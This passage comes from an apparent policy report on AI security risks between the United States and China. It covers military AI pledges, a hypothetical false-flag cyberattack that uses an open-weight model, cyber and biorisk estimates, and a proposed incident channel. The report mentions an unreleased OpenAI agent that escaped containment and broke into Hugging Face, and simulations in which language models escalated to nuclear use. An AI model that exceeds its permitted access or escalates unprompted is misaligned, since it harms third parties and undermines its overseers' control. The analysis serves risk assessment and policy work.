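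Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement, and Qi still described it in June 2026 as a foundation for further cooperation. It is less clear whether Trump and Xi extended it in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But he also described the agreement as applying to major military operations, a much narrower promise. An automatic gun that shoots down an incoming missile might break only the broader promise.

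Xinhua's account of the same meeting includes only a general remark by Xi that AI must always remain under human control, and does not mention military decisions. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. In a written declaration issued that day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI (full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The 2024 sentence therefore remains the clearest published commitment on AI and nuclear weapons that both countries accept.

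Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who also replied to Sisson, proposes adding a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems, which would address attacks that the 2024 statement leaves out. The pledge would be hard to verify, because the same hacking tools can sit on civilian and military networks, and an outsider cannot see which satellites or drones use AI. It might still give commanders a reason to leave nuclear command systems alone.

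### How a third party could start a fight

A government that attacks in its own name at least gives the victim the right enemy. A third party could instead attack one power while posing as the other, and it would have the best chance of success when the two were already close to war. This hypothetical version takes place during a crisis over Taiwan:

1. A third government that wants to weaken both powers downloads a Chinese open-weight model. It has the model study public reports on Volt Typhoon and copy the group's methods.
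2. At two in the morning, the computers that manage containers at two American ports on the Pacific coast fail.
3. Within an hour, investigators find hacked routers and stolen passwords of the kind Volt Typhoon uses. A fake recording of a Chinese officer ordering the attack spreads online.
4. By breakfast, the president's advisers are warning that this may be the start of an invasion of Taiwan and that a day's delay could be costly. China denies responsibility.
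5. The United States disables part of a Chinese military network in response.
6. Three weeks later, investigators trace a payment for one of the attackers' servers to the third government.

The evidence in the third step should have changed officials' confidence very little. Suppose they thought there was an 80% chance that any such attack would come from China. They would expect to see Volt Typhoon's methods in 90% of Chinese attacks and in 60% of attacks by others, because an impostor would copy them. Finding those methods would then raise the probability that China was responsible from 80% to about 86%. If officials wrongly assumed that the methods would appear in only 5% of attacks by others, they would be nearly 99% sure. AI makes copying easier, so an assessor who relies on old assumptions about how hard it is will be too confident.

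The same deception could work against China. An impostor could attack a Chinese payment network with American hacking tools, some of which others already have. In the 2017 WannaCry attack, which damaged computers around the world, North Korean hackers used a tool stolen from the NSA.

Hackers were planting false clues before they had capable AI models. Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained false traces of North Korean work. Security researchers exposed the forgery within weeks, but the United States did not charge the Russian officers until October 2020. No publicly known deception of this kind has led one great power to attack another.

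Governments usually respond to cyberattacks slowly, with sanctions or criminal charges, which gives investigators time to find mistakes. An attack disguised as another country's is most dangerous when leaders believe a war is starting and that they will lose the chance to defend themselves if they wait. The impostor also takes a great risk, since discovery could unite the United States and China against it.

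A state can identify its attacker and still not know whether the attack was intended. Sisson divides a military AI crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The crisis may be initiated by a technical failure, an unauthorised act or a deliberate order. The victim sees only the action and its effects, and has to infer the cause before choosing a response. If the response also relies on AI systems, those systems could fail and begin the cycle again.

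Qi suggests that the two sides first use a communication channel to establish whether an incident is real, local, spoofed or spreading, before discussing who is to blame. They could exchange the time of the incident, the affected sector, signs of fakery and the steps they had taken to contain it. In the port example, a shared record of the forged recording might have gained them a few hours. Kahl proposes that officials also agree on ways to confirm that a voice or text message is genuine, because a fake call on a crisis line could be worse than having no line. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

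### Simulated crises

Researchers have used simulations to study how AI advice might affect such decisions. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from actions that ranged from diplomacy to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times in hard-to-predict ways, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games.

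These results are good reasons not to let a model make such decisions, but they are weak evidence of how likely a war is. The models had only the information the researchers gave them, nobody could die, and real leaders would have advisers, allies and their own fears. Without human players in the same game, it is also impossible to tell whether the models were unusually aggressive. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison using a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found considerable overall agreement between national security experts and simulated players, but significant differences in the particular actions they chose. None of these experiments was mainly about leaders who do not know who attacked them, so the central danger in the port example remains largely untested.

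### Other states, armed groups and drones

The United States and China could also end up fighting each other after joining opposite sides of a smaller war. Kempkey and colleagues treat this risk as the product of four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often that leads to a confrontation between them, and how often they fail to defuse it. They assign no numbers, but an invented example shows why the last factor matters. Suppose great powers take opposite sides in 20% of smaller wars, 10% of those cases produce a confrontation, and diplomats defuse 90% of the confrontations. One smaller war in 500 would then lead to a great-power war. If AI shortened the time for diplomacy and the success rate fell to 80%, the risk would double to one in 250.

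The Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues think this was partly because leaders had hours to decide and patrons could restrain the forces they supported. They think AI will probably weaken these restraints but accept that the effect may be small. A patron's ability to deny involvement can also prevent escalation, as it did when Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022.

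The most immediate danger for the United States and China is in the South China Sea. Chinese vessels regularly confront Philippine ships near a disputed shoal, and the United States has a treaty to defend the Philippines. If a drone boat there misidentified a crewed ship as a target, the two powers could end up in a confrontation that neither government had ordered.

Drones with some AI guidance are already in use. Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target, uses a small computer from the American company Nvidia to recognise targets in the last part of its flight. Fully autonomous swarms had not appeared in Ukraine by August 2026, according to Kempkey and colleagues. But lessons and designs are spreading. Iran improved its Shahed drones using experience from Ukraine and later supplied drones to Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen.

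An armed group with such weapons could attack American or Chinese ships, embassies and air bases overseas. Better guidance would help most when the defender jams the radio link to the pilot, because the drone could continue without the pilot. It would help much less against a large, fixed target such as a fuel depot, which a drone can already find from its coordinates.

Cheap drones can damage nuclear forces. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and hit bombers at several air bases, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. The bombers were parked in the open, so the attack is not evidence that drones can find hidden forces, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Ukraine openly took responsibility, but if similar drones hit American or Chinese bombers during a crisis, the attacker might not. The wreckage would then be weak evidence of who did it, because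 a drone's parts can come from a country that had nothing to do with the attack. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and Russia's Lancet drone uses an American computer.

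## Putting numbers on likelihood and severity

A government with a limited budget must decide whether to spend more on protecting bomber aircraft, protecting water companies or screening DNA orders. Estimates of likelihood and severity let it compare dangers that otherwise have little in common. They also make mistakes easier to find. As Murray and colleagues at SaferAI point out in their method paper, a prediction of "significantly" more harm is hard to prove wrong, but anyone can check a prediction of ten times as much damage against the next year's losses.

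SaferAI's four factors give the basic formula:

*expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success*

The result is an average over many years. An expected harm of $50 million a year could mean a loss of that size every year, or one loss of $5 billion in a century.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten criminal gangs each try to attack a country's regional hospitals five times a year. 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $50 million of damage. The expected annual harm is 10 × 5 × 0.02 × $50m = $50m, from an average of one successful attack a year.

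AI then brings in five more gangs and lets every gang try eight times a year. It also doubles the success rate to 4% and raises the damage to $60 million, because the gangs can attack larger hospitals. The expected harm becomes 15 × 8 × 0.04 × $60m = $288m, so AI adds $238 million a year. No single factor more than doubles, but the total rises almost sixfold because the increases multiply.

Most of these attacks would affect only one hospital group. But if one in 1,000 successful attacks spread nationwide, perhaps through software that many hospitals share, the chance of at least one national emergency in ten years would be about 1% without AI and 4.7% with it.

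A second country faces the same gangs but installs security fixes more slowly, so 6% of attempts succeed there. Its expected harm is 15 × 8 × 0.06 × $60m = $432m. Either the United States or China could be the slower country, depending on the sector.

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and slower fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 | 8 |
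| Chance of success | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $50m | $60m | $60m |
| Average successes per year | 1 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Expected annual harm | $50m | $288m | $432m |
| Chance of a national emergency in ten years | 1% | 4.7% | 7% |

These answers are less precise than they look. If the true value of each of the four factors in the middle column could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, the expected harm could be anywhere from $18 million to $4.6 billion. The realistic range is narrower, because the four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but calculating how much narrower requires a computer.

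### SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues applied this formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. They divided each attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK, and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does. This assumption limits how much help with one step can raise the chance of success. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time, and making one step certain to succeed raises that to only 41%.

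The team first estimated the risk without AI, mostly from data on attacks before many attackers used AI. To estimate the risk with AI, it used scores on two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The best scores available to the team were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Experts looked at the hardest task a model could complete and estimated how much a model with that ability would change each factor.

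The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which still required about 50 sets of estimates from each person. They discussed their estimates and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

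Every estimate came with a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picked a random value from each of one expert's ranges and multiplied the values together, then repeated this many times with different experts. The results show both the average total and the uncertainty around it.

The AI models of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur phishing. The estimated risk fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled hackers. That was plausible in 2025, but part of the fall came from the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the team had used for the world without AI, which left out some of the rare, very large losses that had raised the earlier average.

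The human and simulated experts also disagreed on the one scenario that both assessed. Their probabilities were close, but the humans expected AI to increase the total risk much more, in some cases by over ten times as much. If the humans were right, the results for the other eight scenarios could be far too low.

Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They also lacked good data on failed attacks, and neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. They left out new defences and assumed that safeguards never stop an attacker, both of which make the estimates too high. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI helps with most.

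Newer models have made even some of the comparisons out of date. The inputs date from October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which scored close to the maximum on most older benchmarks. The estimated risk was much higher when the study assumed a hypothetical model that could solve every task on both benchmarks. That estimate is probably a better guide to late 2026, but it would be the same for a model that can just manage every task and one that can do far more.

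The study also found that the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason risk increased. The simulated experts thought attackers would lack the infrastructure for more attempts or would worry about the police. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates have since used AI agents to steal from more than 40 organisations, and the speed of those thefts suggests that the estimate for this factor should be higher.

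The study measures harm as worldwide economic loss, which is a problem for a national security assessment because it doesn't show whether the losses fall on the United States, China or another country. Its targets come from American and British government lists of critical infrastructure, so the scenarios may fit China less well. Espionage is especially hard to measure in dollars, because a stolen submarine design has no market price and its owner may lose no money until a war. An assessment for a government should report deaths, days without essential services and lost military ability separately, even if that makes the risks harder to rank.

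### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency from past cases, so researchers ask people to forecast them. The best-known study is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which Williams, Righetti and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

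In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Over ten years, those rates would amount to about 3% and 14%.

Most participants did not expect AI to pass that test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk was already 1.5%.

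But when the institute surveyed 77 people later in 2025, the median was still 0.3%. Parry and colleagues asked about a slightly broader event, which also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so a stricter definition doesn't explain the lower figure. The difference may be because the second group included different people, or because passing the exam seemed less alarming once it had happened and no epidemic had followed. Either way, people may be poor at predicting how a future result will change their views.

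The second survey accompanied the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better than those without it. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their forecast of an epidemic, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median forecast fell to 0.2%. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of the original answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

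Both surveys counted accidental laboratory leaks as well as attacks, so the risk of a deliberate attack should be lower than their estimates. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, GovAI researcher Righetti (2025) estimated the narrower risk that one to five people deliberately cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti multiplied three factors: the number of people who could make a virus without being stopped, the share of them who would try, and the chance that the virus would spread widely.

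Righetti estimated the annual risk at 0.15% in a world without much AI help. Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make an influenza virus, and that it also produced workable attack plans. The number of capable people rose from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual risk rose to 1.0%. The risk rose proportionally less than the number of people, partly because Righetti thinks the newcomers are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. The plausible range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, gave somewhat lower median estimates of 0.1% without much AI help and 0.6% in the AI scenario.

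The forecasts also suggest that precautions would help. The median expert in the first survey put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders.

### A 21% chance of catastrophe

A much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced a far more alarming number. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 AI experts from 37 countries answered questions about 24 kinds of risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then answer again.

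On average, the experts gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 if governments and companies continued as they were, and a 12% chance with practical and affordable precautions. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, roughly 15 times the institute's 0.3% figure for an epidemic.

Much of that gap comes from differences in the questions. In this survey, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. It could come from a computer virus, a nerve agent or an autonomous weapon. A worldwide cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore qualify.

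The institute reports the median answer in its survey, while Saeri and colleagues report the mean, which a few very high estimates can raise considerably. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%.

The choice of experts probably affected the results too. Some volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts rated only the risks in their own fields. Europeans and North Americans made up 79% of the group, so Chinese views could have had little influence on the results. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe rather than measured frequencies. The ranking, which may be more reliable than the percentages, put weapons and cyberattacks among the three most severe risks.

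Small changes in wording can also have large effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in one survey about when AI will match people at work, the median date moved by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about the automation of labour or about machines that could do most human jobs.

| Forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
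| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| Parry and colleagues | The same, or $1 trillion of damage | 0.3% a year, then 0.2% after the laboratory trial |
| Righetti | Deliberate epidemic by one to five people, with more than 10,000 deaths | 0.15% a year, or 1.0% with strong AI help |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from any AI-enabled weapon or cyberattack | 21% over five years, or 12% with precautions |

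None of these forecasts is specific to the United States or China. That matters more for a cyberattack than for a contagious disease, which would probably reach both countries.

### Official ratings

Governments mostly describe these risks in words and grades. The US intelligence community released its latest annual threat assessment on 18 March 2026, according to *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. The assessment, which leaves out disinformation, calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

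Those phrases show what the agencies consider important, but not how likely an attack is. When American analysts judge likelihood, they use terms that a standing directive defines as percentage ranges. For example, "likely" means 55–80%, and the lowest category, "remote", means 1–5%. This scale works for questions such as whether China is developing a particular weapon, but it is too coarse for rare disasters. A rise in the annual risk of an epidemic from 1% to 5% would stay within one category, and a risk of 0.3% would fall below the scale.

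Vague wording also makes an assessment hard to criticise. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment understates cyber risks. That may be true, but neither side gives a number, so readers can't tell whether the critics think the danger is slightly greater or ten times as great.

China's official grades mainly describe severity. Its cyber incident rules have four levels, from ordinary to especially serious, based on effects such as how long important systems are down and how many people lose services. These levels are closer than a dollar figure to what a government needs to know, but they classify incidents that have already happened and don't estimate probability. China's national AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, grades AI risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has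 spread. Those grades also give little indication of how likely someone is to attack.

The two countries' ratings therefore can't be compared directly. The American "likely" describes an attack's probability and the Chinese "especially serious" describes its severity, so an attack could be both, either or neither.

Aviation has a much stricter standard. According to SaferAI's method paper, American regulators require failures that would bring down an aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators can check this limit because aircraft parts fail often enough in testing to measure and, unlike attackers, don't adapt to defeat inspectors.

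### Common errors in estimates

One error is to count the same improvement twice. Suppose AI helps a gang write malware that security software misses, which raises the chance that the malware runs from 40% to 60%. An assessor who also raises a separate "avoid detection" step from 40% to 60% has turned a 1.5-fold improvement into a 2.25-fold one. SaferAI's team sometimes left out that step for this reason. Adding up whole risks can cause the same error. In the Delphi survey, an AI-designed bioweapon could fall under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so adding the two percentages would count it twice.

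Treating a test score as a probability is also a mistake. A model that solves 55% of Cybench's puzzles doesn't give an attacker a 55% chance of breaking into a well-defended bank. The difference can be large. In Righetti's model, an extra 10% of graduates able to make influenza added less than one percentage point to the annual risk of an epidemic.

Averages based on ordinary attacks leave out tail risk. In the hospital example, suppose each successful attack had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a national emergency that cost $200 billion. Without AI, this would add an average of $200 million a year, four times the $50 million from ordinary attacks. With AI, it would add $960 million. Counting only ordinary attacks would miss most of the risk in both cases. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find such extreme events hard to estimate, and suggest modelling them separately. They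 also think decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a certain amount, which is more useful to a government that could survive many small attacks but not a very large one.

No small group is known to have caused an epidemic in the past 50 years, but that record may also be less reassuring than it seems. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in that time would have been 60% if the true risk were 1% a year, and 93% if it were 0.15%. The record therefore rules out a risk of 10% a year but gives little basis for choosing between Righetti's two estimates. Almost all of those years also came before capable AI models existed.

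Failed or unfinished attempts may not appear in the public record either. Kaelber (2026) notes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the users in the five biological cases Anthropic disclosed had hidden which countries they were in. Whatever those users intended, people can seek this kind of help without the public knowing until a company discloses it.

### The case for low estimates

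Sceptics have good reasons to think many of these numbers are too high. In 2005, a survey of experts for the American senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq did use chlorine in truck bombs, but no attack on the scale people feared took place.

Experts also overestimated what AI could do for novices in the laboratory trial. The median virologist expected 40% of the group with AI to complete the core tasks and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but only 5% did. The groups of forecasters were small, but the result fits earlier research in which specialists gave higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters did. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, both specialists and superforecasters thought biological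 risks less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI or nuclear weapons.

Motive is another reason for doubt. Even in Righetti's model, fewer than one capable person in a million tries to make a virus in a given year. Defences may also be better than the forecasts assume. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

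Some specialists doubt that anyone should put numbers on the risk of terrorism, because attackers choose their methods to avoid defences and experts using similar models have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. Righetti takes this objection seriously and recommends keeping models simple, explaining the reasoning and including a range of experts.

The best reply is that forecasters have erred in both directions. They overestimated what novices could do with the AI models of mid-2025, but they also expected AI to match top virologists at least five years later than it did. The rarity of motives isn't decisive either, because Righetti's estimates already account for it.

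The sceptics' arguments are strongest against the 21% figure, which depends on a broad definition, a mean and a group of people who may be unusually worried, and weaker against an annual epidemic risk of a few tenths of a percent. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths from such an epidemic, so even a 0.1% annual risk means an average of 2,500 deaths a year.

Precautions can also be worth the money even if the estimated risk is low. The first survey's figures were 1.25% without safeguards and DNA screening, and 0.4% with them. If both were ten times too high, the precautions would still prevent an average of about 2,100 deaths a year, using Righetti's death toll. A sceptic could reasonably argue from the lower figures for less expensive precautions, but arguing for none would require evidence that the risk is hundreds of times lower, which 50 quiet years cannot provide.

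## Deciding which risks the two countries share

Some precautions protect both countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that screening every order at American DNA suppliers costs $100 million a year and prevents an average of $80 million of harm in the United States and another $80 million in China. If either government paid for it alone, the cost would exceed the benefit to its own country, but together they would get $160 million of protection for $100 million. With spying, by contrast, one government usually gains what the other loses.

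A shared risk threatens both countries, and each gains from seeing it reduced in the other. An assessor can check whether a risk qualifies by asking four questions:

- Could the same attacker or failure hit both countries?
- Does reducing the risk in one country help the other?
- Is it true that neither country gains when the other is hit?
- Can officials discuss the risk without exposing secrets?

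The question about secrets is of a different kind, because two governments can want to prevent the same thing and still be unable to talk about it.

| Risk | Could hit both? | Does reducing it in one help the other? | Neither gains? | Can officials discuss it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist use of pathogens | Yes, if contagious | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Shared |
| Criminal attacks on banks | Yes | Depends on the method | Usually | Mostly | Largely shared |
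| Unordered attacks by agents | Yes | Yes | Usually | Partly | Shared, but awkward to discuss |
| Nuclear misjudgement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rules, but not systems | Shared, within narrow limits |
| Espionage | No, each is the other's attacker | No | No | No | Not shared |
| Pre-positioning | No, for the same reason | Rarely | No | No | Not shared, except for accidents |

### The mixed cases

Both countries face bank robbery by computer, but a precaution in one can make the other worse off. Suppose a gang attacks 50 American and 50 Chinese banks a year. If American banks improve their defences, the gang might move 20 of its attacks to China, raising the number there by 40%. If the police arrest the gang, attacks fall in both countries. The two countries therefore have a greater shared interest in catching criminals and fixing software they both use than in each country's own defences.

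There is some precedent for police cooperation. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries' drug and law enforcement agencies jointly solved several cases and caught dozens of suspects. Xinhua also reported that Xi Jinping said in November that cooperation against telephone and online fraud had produced results. These are official Chinese accounts of a relationship both leaders wanted to praise. Cooperation is harder against gangs that sometimes work for a government, because that government may gain from leaving them alone.

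Warnings about AI agents are difficult to share because they can reveal sensitive information. Beijing would have learned from a full account of the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI had an unreleased model, what it could do and how the company had failed to contain it. A rival might also gain a little from the break-in if the agents left stolen data where anyone could copy it. But neither government benefits from agents that its own laboratories can't contain, so the two have a common interest even if they have to withhold some details when they talk.

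Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in nuclear talks, especially for China, which has the smaller force to protect. Chinese officers could reasonably suspect that questions about how AI fits into their warning systems were meant to find out how to defeat those systems. The two governments can still agree on rules about human control, as they did in 2024, without describing how their systems work.

Pre-positioning fails nearly every test for a shared risk. If engineers remove Volt Typhoon from an American water company, China loses access it spent years acquiring. But hidden access can cause harm that nobody ordered. If an AI agent maintaining that access shut down the pumps by mistake, the United States would take it for an attack, and China would face retaliation for a decision it never made. Both countries would want to avoid such an accident, so that risk is shared. Discussing it would be nearly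 impossible while China denies that the access exists.

Governments can sometimes limit a risk they don't share. In 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The agreement never covered ordinary spying on governments, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. Opponents keep a bargain like this only while each side benefits, so it needs a different kind of assessment from a danger both countries face.

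### What the governments agreed in 2026

At the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the discussion of AI focused on non-state actors. This fits the table, because these are the attackers both governments can worry about without accusing each other. A favourable assessment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credits the meeting with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Stanford's DigiChina project asked specialists for their views and described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

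The governments also described the summit differently. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but Liu argues that they meant different things by it.

US and Chinese officials met once to discuss AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. The first AI dialogue of Trump's second term came in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met during a weekend of trade talks in New York. The United States proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026).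 China's public account was much less detailed. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, reports "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during consultations on the economy and trade.

Trump and Xi then met at the White House, and each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI side by side. They are almost identical, but the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's text, published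 the next day, doesn't use it.

The difference in names may be only a matter of taste, but it could also lead to a practical disagreement. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who read the American text that way could decide that a mishap with an ordinary coding agent fell outside the channel, while a Chinese counterpart expected a call about it. The texts also differ slightly on the date of the next exchange, which was due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

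The two governments also disagree about what the dialogue should lead to. When asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump opposes any global AI rules and said so again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

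### Bessent's speech and the November exchange

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They would also be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. But he warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

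It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there. But neither Bessent's account of Shenzhen, in AsiaOne, nor Xinhua's mentions a session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods, or a working incident channel. The main AI result Bessent reported was the understanding about military decisions.

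BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is weak evidence of such an agreement, because BigGo is a news aggregator and neither official account, Bessent's or Xinhua's, reported one. Xinhua did report that the two sides would draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

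These talks match the table fairly well. The governments have talked about AI agents, testing and human control, and neither has offered to discuss its spying through the dialogue. They address nuclear danger separately, including in the Shenzhen declaration with Russia. In September, the American and Chinese militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua.

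Terrorists obtaining a contagious pathogen is the clearest shared risk of the six, and the subject on which the two countries have least to hide from each other. Yet the September passages on AI refer only to "risks and benefits" and don't mention biology. Officials may have discussed it privately.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American laboratory discovers one night that one of its AI agents has broken into a Chinese company. The laboratory stops the agent and calls a government duty officer in Washington, who decides whether the incident is serious enough to report. The officer then sends Beijing a short message with the times of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, the systems it reached and whether it is still running. A Chinese officer confirms receipt and passes the details to the company. The two officers stay in contact until both are satisfied that the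 attack is over.

None of the published texts gives these details, and several will be hard to settle. Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose American laboratories have 200 containment failures a year, and agents reach Chinese systems in two of them. If Washington reported all 200, 198 of the reports would be irrelevant to Beijing, and together they would reveal the laboratories' weaknesses. Waiting for confirmed damage in China would reduce the number of reports to two, but they might arrive days late. A better threshold might be evidence that an agent has reached a system in the other country, whether or not anyone has found damage.

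Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such warnings would help when a laboratory knows what its agent has done. In the July break-in, Hugging Face noticed the intruder before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, so for several days the US government would have had no warning to send. The victim's government therefore also needs to be able to ask questions through the same channel.

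EconoTimes notes that public statements also don't say who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert. So far, a finance minister and a vice premier responsible for the economy have led the talks. Their officials know tariffs well, but the person on duty when an alert arrives would need to understand an AI agent's logs and be able to reach each laboratory by phone. On the American side, that knowledge is spread among agencies that don't report to the Treasury.

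The channel also cannot work without the companies, which hold nearly all the evidence. A government could require them to report incidents within a fixed number of hours or rely on them to volunteer. Voluntary reporting is quicker to arrange but least reliable after a serious incident. But a company that must report within six hours will sometimes report something false, and a mistaken message to a rival government is hard to retract.

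A government could also lie, for example by using the channel to blame a runaway agent after its own hackers were caught in a power company's network. An alert is more believable if it arrives before the victim has complained and contains details the victim can check, such as the exact minute the intruder opened a file. Even then, it would show only that the sender knew about the intrusion, not that the intrusion was an accident.

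### The record of earlier hotlines

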